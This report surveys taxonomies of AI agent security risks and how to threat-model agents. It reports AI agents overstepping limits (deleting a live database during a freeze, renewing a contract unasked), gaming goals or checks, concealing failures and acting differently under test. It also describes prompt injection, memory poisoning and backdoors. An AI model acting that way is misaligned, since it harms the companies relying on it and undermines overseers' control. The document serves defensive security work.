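# Classifying the security risks of AI agents by when they arise and how well engineers can already deal with them

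## What AI agents are and why their risks need sorting

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a browser, a file system, an email account or a payment service. Businesses use agents to write software, search the web and handle correspondence, and some agents take many steps without a person approving each one.

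The resulting security risks differ in when they arise and how well engineers can already deal with them. A company may give an agent more access than the job requires, a mistake that security engineers have known for decades how to correct. An outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads, and the defences against that are only partial. The model may also pursue aims that nobody gave it, a problem with no proven remedy. Some of these problems arise as soon as a company starts using an agent, while others depend on more capable models or wider use.

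The term "agent" is still loosely defined. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools for goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued in January by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more specific about the parts. It describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), used almost the same wording in October but called the systems "SI agents",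 for "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 imposed that term on federal agencies, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains.

### How an agent works

Take a company that puts an agent in charge of its customer mailbox. The company writes the goal in plain language: answer routine questions about orders, and pass complaints to a member of staff. The model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it can do nothing else. Around it sits the harness (NIST's scaffolding), the software that runs the model's loop, holds its memory and passes its actions to tools. A morning's work might go like this:

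1. The harness assembles the model's input: the company's instructions, a list of available tools (open a message, look up an order, send an email, save a note) and any notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model produces a request to open the oldest unread message. The harness checks that the agent may use that tool, runs it and adds the message to the model's input.
3. A customer wants to know where her parcel is. The model requests an order lookup, and the harness adds the answer: the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday.
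4. The model writes a reply and requests that the email tool send it. The customer now has a letter from the company that no employee has read.
5. The model asks to save a note that this customer prefers updates by text message. The harness stores the note and loads it the next time she writes.
6. The loop begins again with the next message, and ends when the mailbox is empty or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

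The model receives all its input (the company's instructions, the customer's messages, the database results and last month's notes) as one stretch of text, and several attacks depend on this. The permission check in step 2, however, runs in ordinary software, which the company can program to refuse an action regardless of the model's output.

In larger systems, one agent may split a job among several sub-agents, each with its own loop and tools, and collect their results.

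### From chatbot to agent

If the company had given its staff a chatbot instead, an employee would paste in the customer's question, read the draft reply, and decide whether to send it. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) compare the two arrangements point by point in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

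An agent differs from a chatbot most obviously in taking actions that no human directly chose. Its work also gets less human review. A person has to read a chatbot's answer to use it, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps before it reports back. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that carries out fifty actions and presents three for approval, which they call an illusion of oversight.

An agent also takes input from more sources than a chatbot does. Employees decide what the chatbot's model sees, but anyone who knows the company's address can put text in front of the mailbox agent's model, and outsiders' text can also reach it through any web page or document the agent opens. A basic chatbot retains nothing once the conversation ends, while an agent's stored notes can carry a false or hostile entry from one session into the next. If a supplier's agent answers the company's agent, the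 reply becomes input with no person in between, and a compromised agent can pass hostile text along.

There is no sharp line between chatbots and agents, and as Hayum and colleagues acknowledge, a chatbot with web search or saved memory already has some features of an agent. A company's risk also depends on what the agent is able to do, not just on the model it runs on. An agent that can only save drafts may use the same model as one that can send mail and issue refunds, but a successful attack on the second does far more damage.

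Agents also differ from conventional software in ways that make them harder to defend. A programmer can trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines of code, fix them and test that the fault has gone. An agent's behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, and the same input may produce different output at different times. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaved, but they find it hard to confirm that the weakness has gone or that the fix holds in other settings.

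### Basic security terms

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent treats hostile text as an instruction. In direct injection, a user types the text. In indirect injection, the agent encounters it in a web page, document or message. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example that fits the mailbox agent, in which an email from a stranger contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

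The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text from a form as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and simply predicts the next token, or fragment of text. The centre therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises developers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to manage a risk that no product can fully remove.

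In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later relies on. An email might lead the mailbox agent to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Even if staff deleted the email, the note would remain, and the agent could treat it as the company's own record in a later session. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed memory poisoning, prompt injection and weaknesses in the supply of tools among the attack surfaces specific to agents.

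Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The mailbox agent needs to look up orders, but not to change them or open the payroll files. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the common temptation to let an agent inherit the rights of the employee it works for. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said in remarks that appear in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

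A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It doesn't stop a prompt injection from succeeding, but it reduces the damage. A hostile email that achieves little against an agent in a tight sandbox could lead to stolen data when used against one that can reach the whole file system and the passwords in it.

Sandboxes and access limits are deterministic controls, which ordinary software outside the model enforces the same way every time. A probabilistic control relies on a trained model's judgement, so it sometimes fails. One example is a second model that scans incoming mail for hidden commands. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent with a fixed plan to read Bob's email, write a reply and send it to Bob. Hidden text in the email leads the agent to record the attacker's address as Bob's. A scanner may miss this, but a few lines of code that compare the address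 with a list of approved contacts will block the message every time, provided the list is correct. If the hidden text instead corrupts free text, such as a written summary, there may be no rule that would catch the change, so Hayum and colleagues rely on human review.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. One form of misalignment is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep the number of unanswered messages low might archive complaints unread. It can do this without an outsider's involvement and with only the access its job requires. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, including actions that result from prompt injection under "misaligned agent actions". The narrower sense, which excludes those actions, is more useful for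 sorting risks because a filter against hostile text can't prevent failures that involve no hostile text.

### The questions NIST put to the industry

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the former AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*) asked developers, users and security researchers for information on securing agents. The request excluded flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. It also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which the Frontier Model Forum likewise treats as a separate matter. An agent that a criminal runs to break into a bank is doing what its operator wants, and it lets the criminal break in faster. Agent security fails if the criminal hijacks the bank's own agent.

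Within those limits, NIST distinguished three sources of risk. The first is hostile input, such as the booby-trapped email. Corrupted tools also belong here, because whatever a tool returns goes straight into the model's input. The second is a compromised model, which somebody tampered with before the company installed it. For instance, they may have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. The third is a model that nobody has attacked or altered but that does harm anyway, through specification gaming or other misaligned aims.

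NIST classified data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in a model's training material, in two different ways. The formal notice groups it with hostile input, while the announcement four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, groups it with compromised models. The announcement's grouping is better for a company that buys its model from someone else, because the fault is already in the model on delivery and inspecting incoming messages will not find it.

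Official practice has since hardened the boundary around harm without an attacker. In October NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, and they expressly excluded actions that stem from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. NIST is also considering a split in its main guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. The category is not hypothetical: four AI laboratories disclosed roughly thirty cases of unauthorised action in training or testing between July and October 2026, by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

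A company that knows where a risk comes from still needs to know when it arises and how good the defences are before it can decide what to do about it first. NIST asked how threats to agents have changed over time and how they are likely to evolve. It also asked which controls could make agents more secure, and how mature those methods are "in research and in practice". Both questions were among the nine that NIST asked respondents to put first if they were short of time. NIST also asked how mature the methods are for assessing threats and for monitoring agents at work, and how controls might have to change as agents become more capable and the threats develop.

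NIST's request for information drew more than eighty substantive replies, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Respondents most often named indirect prompt injection as the leading threat. They most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls on the agent while it runs, and they regarded continuous monitoring as essential but immature. NIST's own digest, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Many of the respondents sell agents or products to secure them, so their agreement is evidence of what practitioners believe and recommend, not of how well any defence works.

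NIST asked its questions separately and gave no scheme for combining the answers, and no such scheme has been generally accepted since. The two scales used here, deployment horizon and engineering maturity, are a synthesis of those questions. A risk's deployment horizon is the point at which it becomes real, stated as a date, a level of model capability or a stage of adoption. Engineering maturity is how far a defence has progressed from an idea, through tests against determined attackers, to standard practice.

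In the mailbox example, excessive access and prompt injection share a horizon, since both are present as soon as the agent opens mail from strangers. The defences against them differ greatly in maturity. The company can fix excessive access that same day by withdrawing the agent's access to the payroll files, but it can only reduce the chance that a hostile email succeeds and limit the damage if one does. Memory poisoning becomes possible later, when the company lets the agent keep notes. A model that can secretly work against the company may be further off still, but work on any defence that takes years to develop may have to start well before such a model arrives.

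## What existing security taxonomies sort by

Security organisations and researchers have published several taxonomies of agent risks. Some list threats, some follow the attacker's steps, and others group risks by system layer, cause of failure or the agent's degree of independence. None of the schemes below sorts risks by when they arise or how well engineers can already deal with them, though several contain partial information about one or the other.

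### Lists of threats

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of flaws in web software. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) describes seventeen threats to agents, each with a definition and suggested countermeasures. The list starts with memory poisoning (T1), tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3), and ends with compromise of the supply chain (T17), meaning the outside models, libraries and tools that developers use to build an agent.

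A developer can work out which threats apply by answering a series of questions about the system. The first is whether the agent decides for itself which steps to take. If it does, the relevant threats include manipulation of its goals, deceptive behaviour and actions that nobody can trace. The next is whether the agent relies on stored memory. If it does, the threats also include memory poisoning and cascading hallucination, in which an agent invents a fact, stores it and later builds on it.

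OWASP (2025) also publishes a shorter list of the most critical risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose 2026 edition came out in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. The risks are, in order, agent goal hijack, tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, attach a named incident to six of the ten. For goal hijack they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

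These lists work well as checklists, but their entries overlap. In the longer list, OWASP mentions agent hijacking, where hostile data redirects an agent, under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. The entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) has two definitions. The summary table limits it to agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", while the detailed description also includes cases where attackers exploit prompt injection. A company that relied on the second definition might install a filter for hostile text and wrongly consider T7 covered.

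### Attack steps and system layers

ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts by what an attacker does. It separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting in or carrying data out), from techniques, the means of achieving them. An investigator can use it to lay out a break-in step by step and compare it with earlier cases. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) used version 2026.01, consulted in September.

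A catalogue of attacker behaviour has no natural place for an agent that archives complaints unread to meet a target, because no attacker is involved. It may also miss some attacks on agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain say that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses of the models and may overlook attacks unique to agents. The agencies still recommend both organisations' work for threat modelling. They do not mention OWASP's newer Top 10 for agents in this criticism, but they include it in their reading list.

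MAESTRO sorts threats by their location in the system. It divides an agent system into layers, such as the model, its data, the agent framework and the infrastructure, and the analyst looks for threats in each. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE, an older method named after six kinds of software threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Layers can help a large company assign problems to teams, since those who run the network rarely choose the model. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO but did not build its own list on it. OWASP thinks formal methods can deter newcomers, and it wanted to leave out the ordinary software and machine-learning threats that MAESTRO also covers.

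### Kinds of cause

The six agencies sort risks by cause. The Australian Signals Directorate first published their guidance on 1 May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security last modified in September, has the same five categories.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them.

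Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking permissions only at startup or not isolating agents' environments from one another. Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, from misreading a request to deceiving their operators. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In one scenario, planning agents keep passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources, and later agents then accept invented results as true. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action, for example because several agents each contributed to approving a payment.

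This sorting helps a company find decisions it can change. But the behaviour category is less helpful than the others because it includes both specification gaming, which needs no attacker, and prompt injection, which does. The agencies illustrate the category with an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it can write to the whole file system. Narrower access would have prevented the loss, so the case could equally illustrate privilege risk.

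### New failures and failures without an attacker

Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy in 2025 that separates failure modes new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. OWASP similarly separates new threats from agentic variations of existing ones. A security team can use this distinction to judge where its experience with chatbots will carry over.

How new a risk is doesn't reliably show whether a good defence exists. Researchers had demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing Chat by 2023, and the attack still has no complete remedy. Forged messages between agents are a newer problem, but OWASP's first suggested countermeasure is cryptographic message authentication, which engineers have long used between ordinary programs.

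*Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains how Cisco, the network equipment company, revised its categories after nine months of use. The first version separated prompt injection from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety limits. Cisco found that researchers were likely to disagree about the hardest cases, and that automated detectors became less reliable when forced to separate such similar categories. It merged the two under "goal hijacking" and kept finer distinctions, such as the source of the input, at a lower level.

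Cisco also added a category for "agentic autonomy failures", which involve no identifiable outside instruction. It has three parts:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent goes beyond the authority it has, for instance by skipping an approval.
- **Goal drift:** the agent adds unauthorised work, substitutes another goal or gradually abandons its constraints.
- **Reward hacking:** the agent pursues the appearance of success, perhaps by gaming a metric or getting around a check on its work.

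If a user, an attacker, a tool or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, Cisco counts the case as goal hijacking instead. Cisco separates the two problems because they call for different controls. NIST, NSA and CISA draw a similar boundary around "uninstructed" actions. Applying this distinction requires a full record of what the agent read, because without one an investigator can't rule out a hidden instruction.

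Security taxonomies can use the same term for different risks. In OWASP's list for language-model applications, "excessive agency" means that designers gave a system too much functionality, permission or independence. Cisco uses the term for an agent that exceeds what it was allowed to do. A company can correct the first problem by withdrawing permissions, but the second may persist even after the company has written sensible rules. Taxonomies also classify the same incident differently. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this as an example of rogue agents, a category they associate with misalignment and concealment, while Cisco classifies it as excessive agency. Adding up incident counts from different taxonomies therefore requires checking their definitions first.

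### Four tags for each threat

Baek and colleagues argue that sorting by any single feature hides how an attack moves through a system. They reviewed 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026, grouped the threats into 32 families and described each family with four sets of tags. In their notation, a threat is T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

- **S, the affected surface,** is the part of the system where the damage appears. It may be the agent's goal and state, its reasoning and planning, its memory and knowledge, its actions and tools, or the policies that govern these. Infrastructure, the supply chain and human oversight also count as surfaces.
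- **B, the boundary,** is the interface through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads. The main boundaries lie between the agent and humans, other agents, tools and services, or the wider environment.
- **P, the violated property,** is what security has failed to protect. The list includes confidentiality, availability and, for robots, physical safety. It also includes the integrity of the agent's goals, knowledge, authorised actions and trust relationships, as well as the ability of people to oversee the agent and account for its actions.
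- **A, the architecture,** is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. It may be a single agent, a hierarchy under a supervisor, a pipeline, a group of peers or a network whose connections can change. A sixth label covers multi-agent systems that the reviewers could not classify.

Three experiments in the review illustrate the benefit. In AgentDojo, a test environment for tool-using agents, hostile instructions inside a tool's output redirect a single agent. In AiTM, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and makes the recipients change their answers. In MAMA, one agent extracts personal data that only another agent held. AiTM shares a surface with AgentDojo, because both attack the agent's reasoning, and a boundary with MAMA, because both work through communication between agents. The property tag separates AiTM from MAMA, since AiTM changes what agents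 do while MAMA breaches confidentiality.

Unlike the other tags, the architecture tag describes the state of research. If a threat family lacks the tag for pipelines, the reviewed studies did not test it in a pipeline, so the missing tag is not evidence that a company's own pipeline is safe. The tags also summarise whole families, so two tags in the same row may come from different experiments.

### Levels of autonomy

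*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) sorts threats by how much an agent can do on its own. At the first level, cognitive autonomy, the agent perceives, reasons, plans and remembers. At the second, executional autonomy, it uses tools to change things outside itself. At the third, collective autonomy, agents exchange messages, divide up work and may produce results that no single agent would have. The same fault can have larger consequences at higher levels. A hallucination leads to a wrong answer at the first level, a wrong action at the second and a falsehood that spreads from agent to agent at the third.

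Zhang and colleagues assign each threat to the level where the weakness originates. They put indirect prompt injection at the first level because it exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data, even though the harm occurs at the second level, when the agent acts. In their main example, which crosses all three levels, a poisoned entry in an agent's memory misleads its reasoning, the agent writes and runs a malicious script, and it then emails the script to other agents, which pass it on.

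A separate scale describes the consequences. A "cognitive bypass" affects one interaction without lasting effects. "State corruption" persists in memory and can influence any later task. A "reality breach" damages files, finances or machines, or takes data out of the organisation. A "systemic cascade" spreads through a network of agents.

Zhang and colleagues also compare defences across the levels. At the first level, developers mainly filter inputs, monitor the model and train it to resist attacks. At the second, they increasingly use sandboxes, least privilege and records of each action. Defences at the third level are "nascent". Researchers have made progress on authenticating agents to one another and making their group decisions reliable, but have no complete design for preventing a system-wide collapse.

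### One attack in four schemes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare several suppliers' prices. The agent has a browser, an email account and access to the company's shared drive. One supplier's web page contains hidden instructions to collect the company's contracts and email them to an outside address, and the agent follows them.

In OWASP's Top 10, the attack begins as agent goal hijack. It also involves tool misuse, because the agent used a legitimate email tool harmfully. If the agent had no business reason to open the contracts, privilege abuse may apply too. The list gives the security team a recognised name for the attack and, in EchoLeak, a precedent to study, but it does not show which of the three entries the team should address first.

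Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discusses prompt injection under behaviour risks, so the hidden instruction would belong there. The company could use the other categories to look for further causes. It might have granted access to the whole drive for a task that needed none of it (privilege), or left the email tool open to any address (design and configuration). The logs might record only that an authorised agent sent an email (accountability). The company can remove several of these causes, even though it does not control the supplier's web page.

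Baek and colleagues split this attack between two rows. The hidden text falls under instruction hijacking, which affects reasoning and planning and violates the integrity of the agent's goals and trust relationships. The loss of the contracts falls under contextual data leakage, which affects memory and knowledge and violates confidentiality. The page came in across the agent's boundary with the environment, and the contracts went out across its boundary with tools, so a defender can put a control at either. Baek and colleagues deliberately leave the order of events out of their tags, so the defender has to reconstruct the attack's path separately.

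Zhang and colleagues would place the weakness at the first level, cognitive bypass, and the damage at the second, reality breach, which occurs when the email leaves the company. If the agent had no email tool or other way to send information out, the same hidden text might produce only a misleading price comparison. If the email went to another company's agent and that agent obeyed instructions in it, the attack would reach the third level. Of the four schemes, this one shows most directly how the consequences of one weakness grow as an agent gains tools and contacts.

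### Information on time and on defences

The table compares what each scheme offers to someone who wants to know when a risk arises and how good the defences are.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Clues about time | Clues about defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP threat list | Threat | Questions about which features an agent has | Unrated countermeasures, with a few remarks on gaps |
| OWASP Top 10 | Threat | Named incidents for six of ten entries | Suggested mitigations |
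| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic and technique | Case studies of past attacks | Mitigations for techniques |
| MAESTRO | System layer | None from the layers | None from the layers |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Cause | None from the categories | Unrated practices and a warning about the whole field |
| Microsoft | New or known failure | Whether the failure predates agents | None from the split |
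| Cisco | Outside direction or the agent's own failure | Recent incidents | Suggested controls |
| Baek and colleagues | Surface, boundary, property and architecture | None from the tags | A separate review of how researchers test attacks and defences |
| Zhang and colleagues | Level of autonomy | An order of growing capability | A general judgement for each level |

OWASP's questions come close to sorting threats by deployment horizon, expressed as a stage of adoption. A company that plans to give an agent stored memory next spring can see from the second question that memory poisoning will become relevant then. But the questions don't indicate when threats that depend on the model's capability will arise. The first question flags deceptive behaviour for any agent that chooses its own steps, whether or not its model can yet deceive its operators.

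Companies need not meet the risks in the order of Zhang and colleagues' autonomy levels, even though these levels look more like a timeline. A mailbox agent may well send email, a second-level ability, before it keeps notes, which expose it to memory poisoning, a first-level threat. Zhang and colleagues also discuss taxonomies that follow a model's life cycle from data through training to deployment. These are ordered in time, but by the stage at which a flaw enters the model. A backdoor introduced in training may not matter to a particular company until it buys the model years later.

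Incidents provide better evidence on timing, since a risk that has already caused harm is plainly present for some users. OWASP (2026) has begun to use such evidence in its separate list for language-model applications. According to Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity, the 2026 edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and excessive agency now stands third. But incident records cover only past events, so they can't show when a risk that depends on future models will arrive. A high rank also doesn't show whether anyone has a good defence. Neither does a severity score, since a severe risk may have a simple, established remedy while a milder one has none. OWASP is drafting a severity scoring system, now at version 0.8, that accounts for features that make an agent amplify a risk.

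Information about defences appears mostly in scattered remarks. OWASP notes that work on misaligned and deceptive behaviour is at an early stage, and that language models do not yet have cryptographic attestation, which lets a system prove that nobody has altered it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nonetheless list attestation of an agent's code as a best practice, alongside least privilege. Proving that code is unmodified is easier than proving the same of a model, but the list does not show how ready code attestation or least privilege is for use. The agencies warn that standards and evaluation methods for agents as a whole remain immature, so they advise gradual adoption. Baek and colleagues come closest to testing the evidence itself. They found that only seven of the 22 attack studies they examined in detail evaluated a defence.

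A company that doesn't know each risk's horizon can misdirect its security budget. The company whose agent lost the contracts, for example, might divide its budget evenly among the entries in OWASP's Top 10. It would then spend money on protecting messages between agents and preventing cascades through agent networks, although it has only one agent. Those risks can wait until it connects a second agent, but goal hijack needs attention now.

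The company also needs to know how mature the defences are to choose the right kind of response. Removing unneeded access to the shared drive is a simple repair. Hostile web pages call for restricting use, and the company has to decide whether any agent that browses the web should be able to read contracts and send email. If an agent might set its own aims, the company has to decide how much work to entrust to it. A threat list can show all three problems as equal entries.

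## How to build a threat model for an agent

A threat model describes what a company wants to protect and from whom, which entry points could be used against it, and what assumptions the analysis makes. It covers one deployment, so it can leave out much of what a general taxonomy lists. Security engineers have built threat models for ordinary software for decades. For an agent, they also have to state what they assume about the agent itself, because it chooses its own actions and can do harm even when every other component works as designed.

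There is no standard procedure for building a threat model for an agent. The six steps below combine advice from OpenAI's guide for companies that deploy agents, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), with preparations recommended at a NIST workshop by Saul (2026), who manages an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services.

### The six steps

The team begins by listing what it wants to protect. The list should cover data and money, and also the company's commitments, since an agent can enter into contracts on the company's behalf. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. The list should also record which losses are permanent. For example, a company can restore an altered record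 from a backup, but it can't undo the exposure of a customer file that a stranger has read.

The second step is to draw a diagram of how data and authority flow. The diagram traces documents, messages and tool results into the model and out again. It also shows which passwords, keys and rights each component holds, and on whose behalf the component acts. Saul advises teams to list every identity that belongs to a program, such as a service account or an API key (a password that one program uses to access another).

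Authority is easy to overlook because an agent may have rights that nobody deliberately gave it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the tools, E the environment they run in and P the privileges available. Risk arises when P exceeds what the task needs and the tools give the agent access to the excess. If the agent runs on a server that stores a cloud password, any command it runs there may be able to use that password. Goel calls such inherited rights ambient authority.

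Third, the team marks every point where untrusted content enters the system. This content includes web pages, emails from strangers, results from outside tools, and any notes the agent saved after reading such material. Systems that only employees use need the same scrutiny. Hayum and colleagues point out that a careless employee may paste unvetted text into a file the agent reads, and that an agent with a web search tool may not be in a trusted environment.

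Fourth, the team writes down what an attacker can do. Goel's attacker can put text in front of the agent through prompts, code repositories or outside data, but can't alter the agent's code or the infrastructure. Goel also excludes attacks on the model's training and on the hardware. These exclusions are reasonable if the company knows it is making them. Leaving out attacks on training, for instance, means trusting the model supplier.

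The fifth step is to state what the team assumes about the agent. The team may assume that the agent is sound but open to hijacking, that it is sound but prone to error, or that it might be pursuing its own aims.

Finally, the team traces each path from an entry point to a loss and looks for a boundary that would block the path even if the model did everything wrong. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. For an agent that drafts replies for a person to send, that effect could include leaking customer records, because the agent reads the records before the person reviews the draft, and approval of the email would not stop a leak by another route. At this stage, the team can use a taxonomy as a checklist to find paths it has missed.

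### Why instructions and data mix

All of an agent's input reaches the model as one stretch of text, so the model can't reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

Better labels would solve only part of the problem, since people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. A developer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to read the installation guide and follow it, so the agent can't ignore every command in a document. It has to work out which commands serve the developer's purpose, and an attacker can write one that only appears to serve it.

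Researchers have tried to detect injected commands, to train models to favour genuine instructions, and to mark for the model which text is data. According to the NCSC, these methods only overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. The Record notes that the traditional remedies for a confused deputy don't apply to language models. One such remedy is to check each request against the rights of whoever made it, but after a model has read a manager's instructions and a stranger's email together, nobody can be certain which of them led to a particular request.

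STRIDE is an older method in which an analyst typically draws the system's data flows, marks the trust boundaries where data passes from less trusted parts to more trusted ones, and looks for six kinds of threat. OpenAI still recommends it for agents. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) also aligned their threat groups with STRIDE in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, which studies four protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. STRIDE's categories still apply to real problems. Spoofing, for example, covers a fault the paper measured, in which an agent connected to several tool servers runs a tool from the wrong provider.

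The analyst can't carry over the assumption that input is safe once it has passed a check at the boundary. Hostile text that gets past a filter can still direct the model, so the analyst should treat every later request from that model as if the text's author might have made it. A search for elevated privilege may also find nothing, because an agent, like any confused deputy, can be tricked into misusing privileges it already has. STRIDE describes attacks, so the analyst has to add the paths to harm that begin with a mistake or a misaligned aim.

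The practical response is to enforce the agent's limits outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which states that "The model is never the control." Suppose an agent answers employees' questions from personnel files. A written instruction to show each employee only their own file will fail once someone persuades the agent to ignore it. If the database query returns only the files that the employee may open, the model never receives the others and so cannot reveal them.

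### Three assumptions about the agent

Goel assumes agents are "benign but fallible", meaning they try to follow their instructions but may make mistakes or fall for hostile input. Separating these two weaknesses helps because they need different defences and tests. OpenAI's invoice agent can serve as an example.

Suppose first that the agent works as intended unless someone hijacks it. The main danger is an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different bank account. The company can limit whose documents the agent reads, scan those documents for commands, and have ordinary software reject payments to any account that isn't on file. Average success rates offer little reassurance because an attacker can keep trying until something works. This is why Willison calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

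If the agent is sound but prone to error, it can cause harm even when the documents it reads are honest. It might pay an invoice twice, or renew the subscription because it believes this is part of the job. A scan for hostile text would not catch these errors. Spending limits, a check for duplicates, human approval of new commitments and a delay during which staff can cancel a payment would all help. Testing is more informative here than for hijacking, because no attacker is searching for the weakest point. A company that runs the agent on a thousand old invoices learns roughly how often it will fail on similar ones.

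An agent may pursue its own aims, for example by concealing a failed payment to keep its record clean or looking for a way around the approval step. It can do this without being prompted by a hostile document, and it may already have the access it needs. The company has to add controls that the agent can't reach or alter, and monitors that don't depend on its honesty. Tests are weaker evidence for such an agent, because it may behave differently if it recognises a test. According to the National Law Review, NIST, NSA and CISA advised operators in October 2026 to keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Investigators who use models to check the facts of an incident should include some from outside the agent's model family.

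Goel's small experiment shows the first two weaknesses in one simple agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. Goel ran each scenario ten times before adding any defences. With no attacker involved, the agent used a command shell in 40% of runs for a job that needed only file access. When Goel planted instructions in repository files, the agent followed them in 90% of runs. The results show that an agent can exceed its task with or without an attacker, but the runs were too few and the agent too basic to predict failure rates for current products.

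Designers of defences rarely consider that an agent may have aims of its own. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users control what an agent may do. Six stated no threat model. Of the other fifteen, ten treated the agent as benign but fallible, six guarded against third-party tools, two against other outside data and one against the agent's provider, with some systems counted more than once. Twelve of the fifteen tried to protect the whole course of the agent's task, while three tried only to stop data from leaving.

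None of the stated threat models covers a misaligned agent. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules deterministically, which might also restrain a misaligned agent, but their designers did not set out to stop an agent that searches for gaps in the rules. Michael and Roesner recommend that future designers state their threat models explicitly and consider a wider range of adversaries, including malicious users and the provider.

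### Instructed and uninstructed actions

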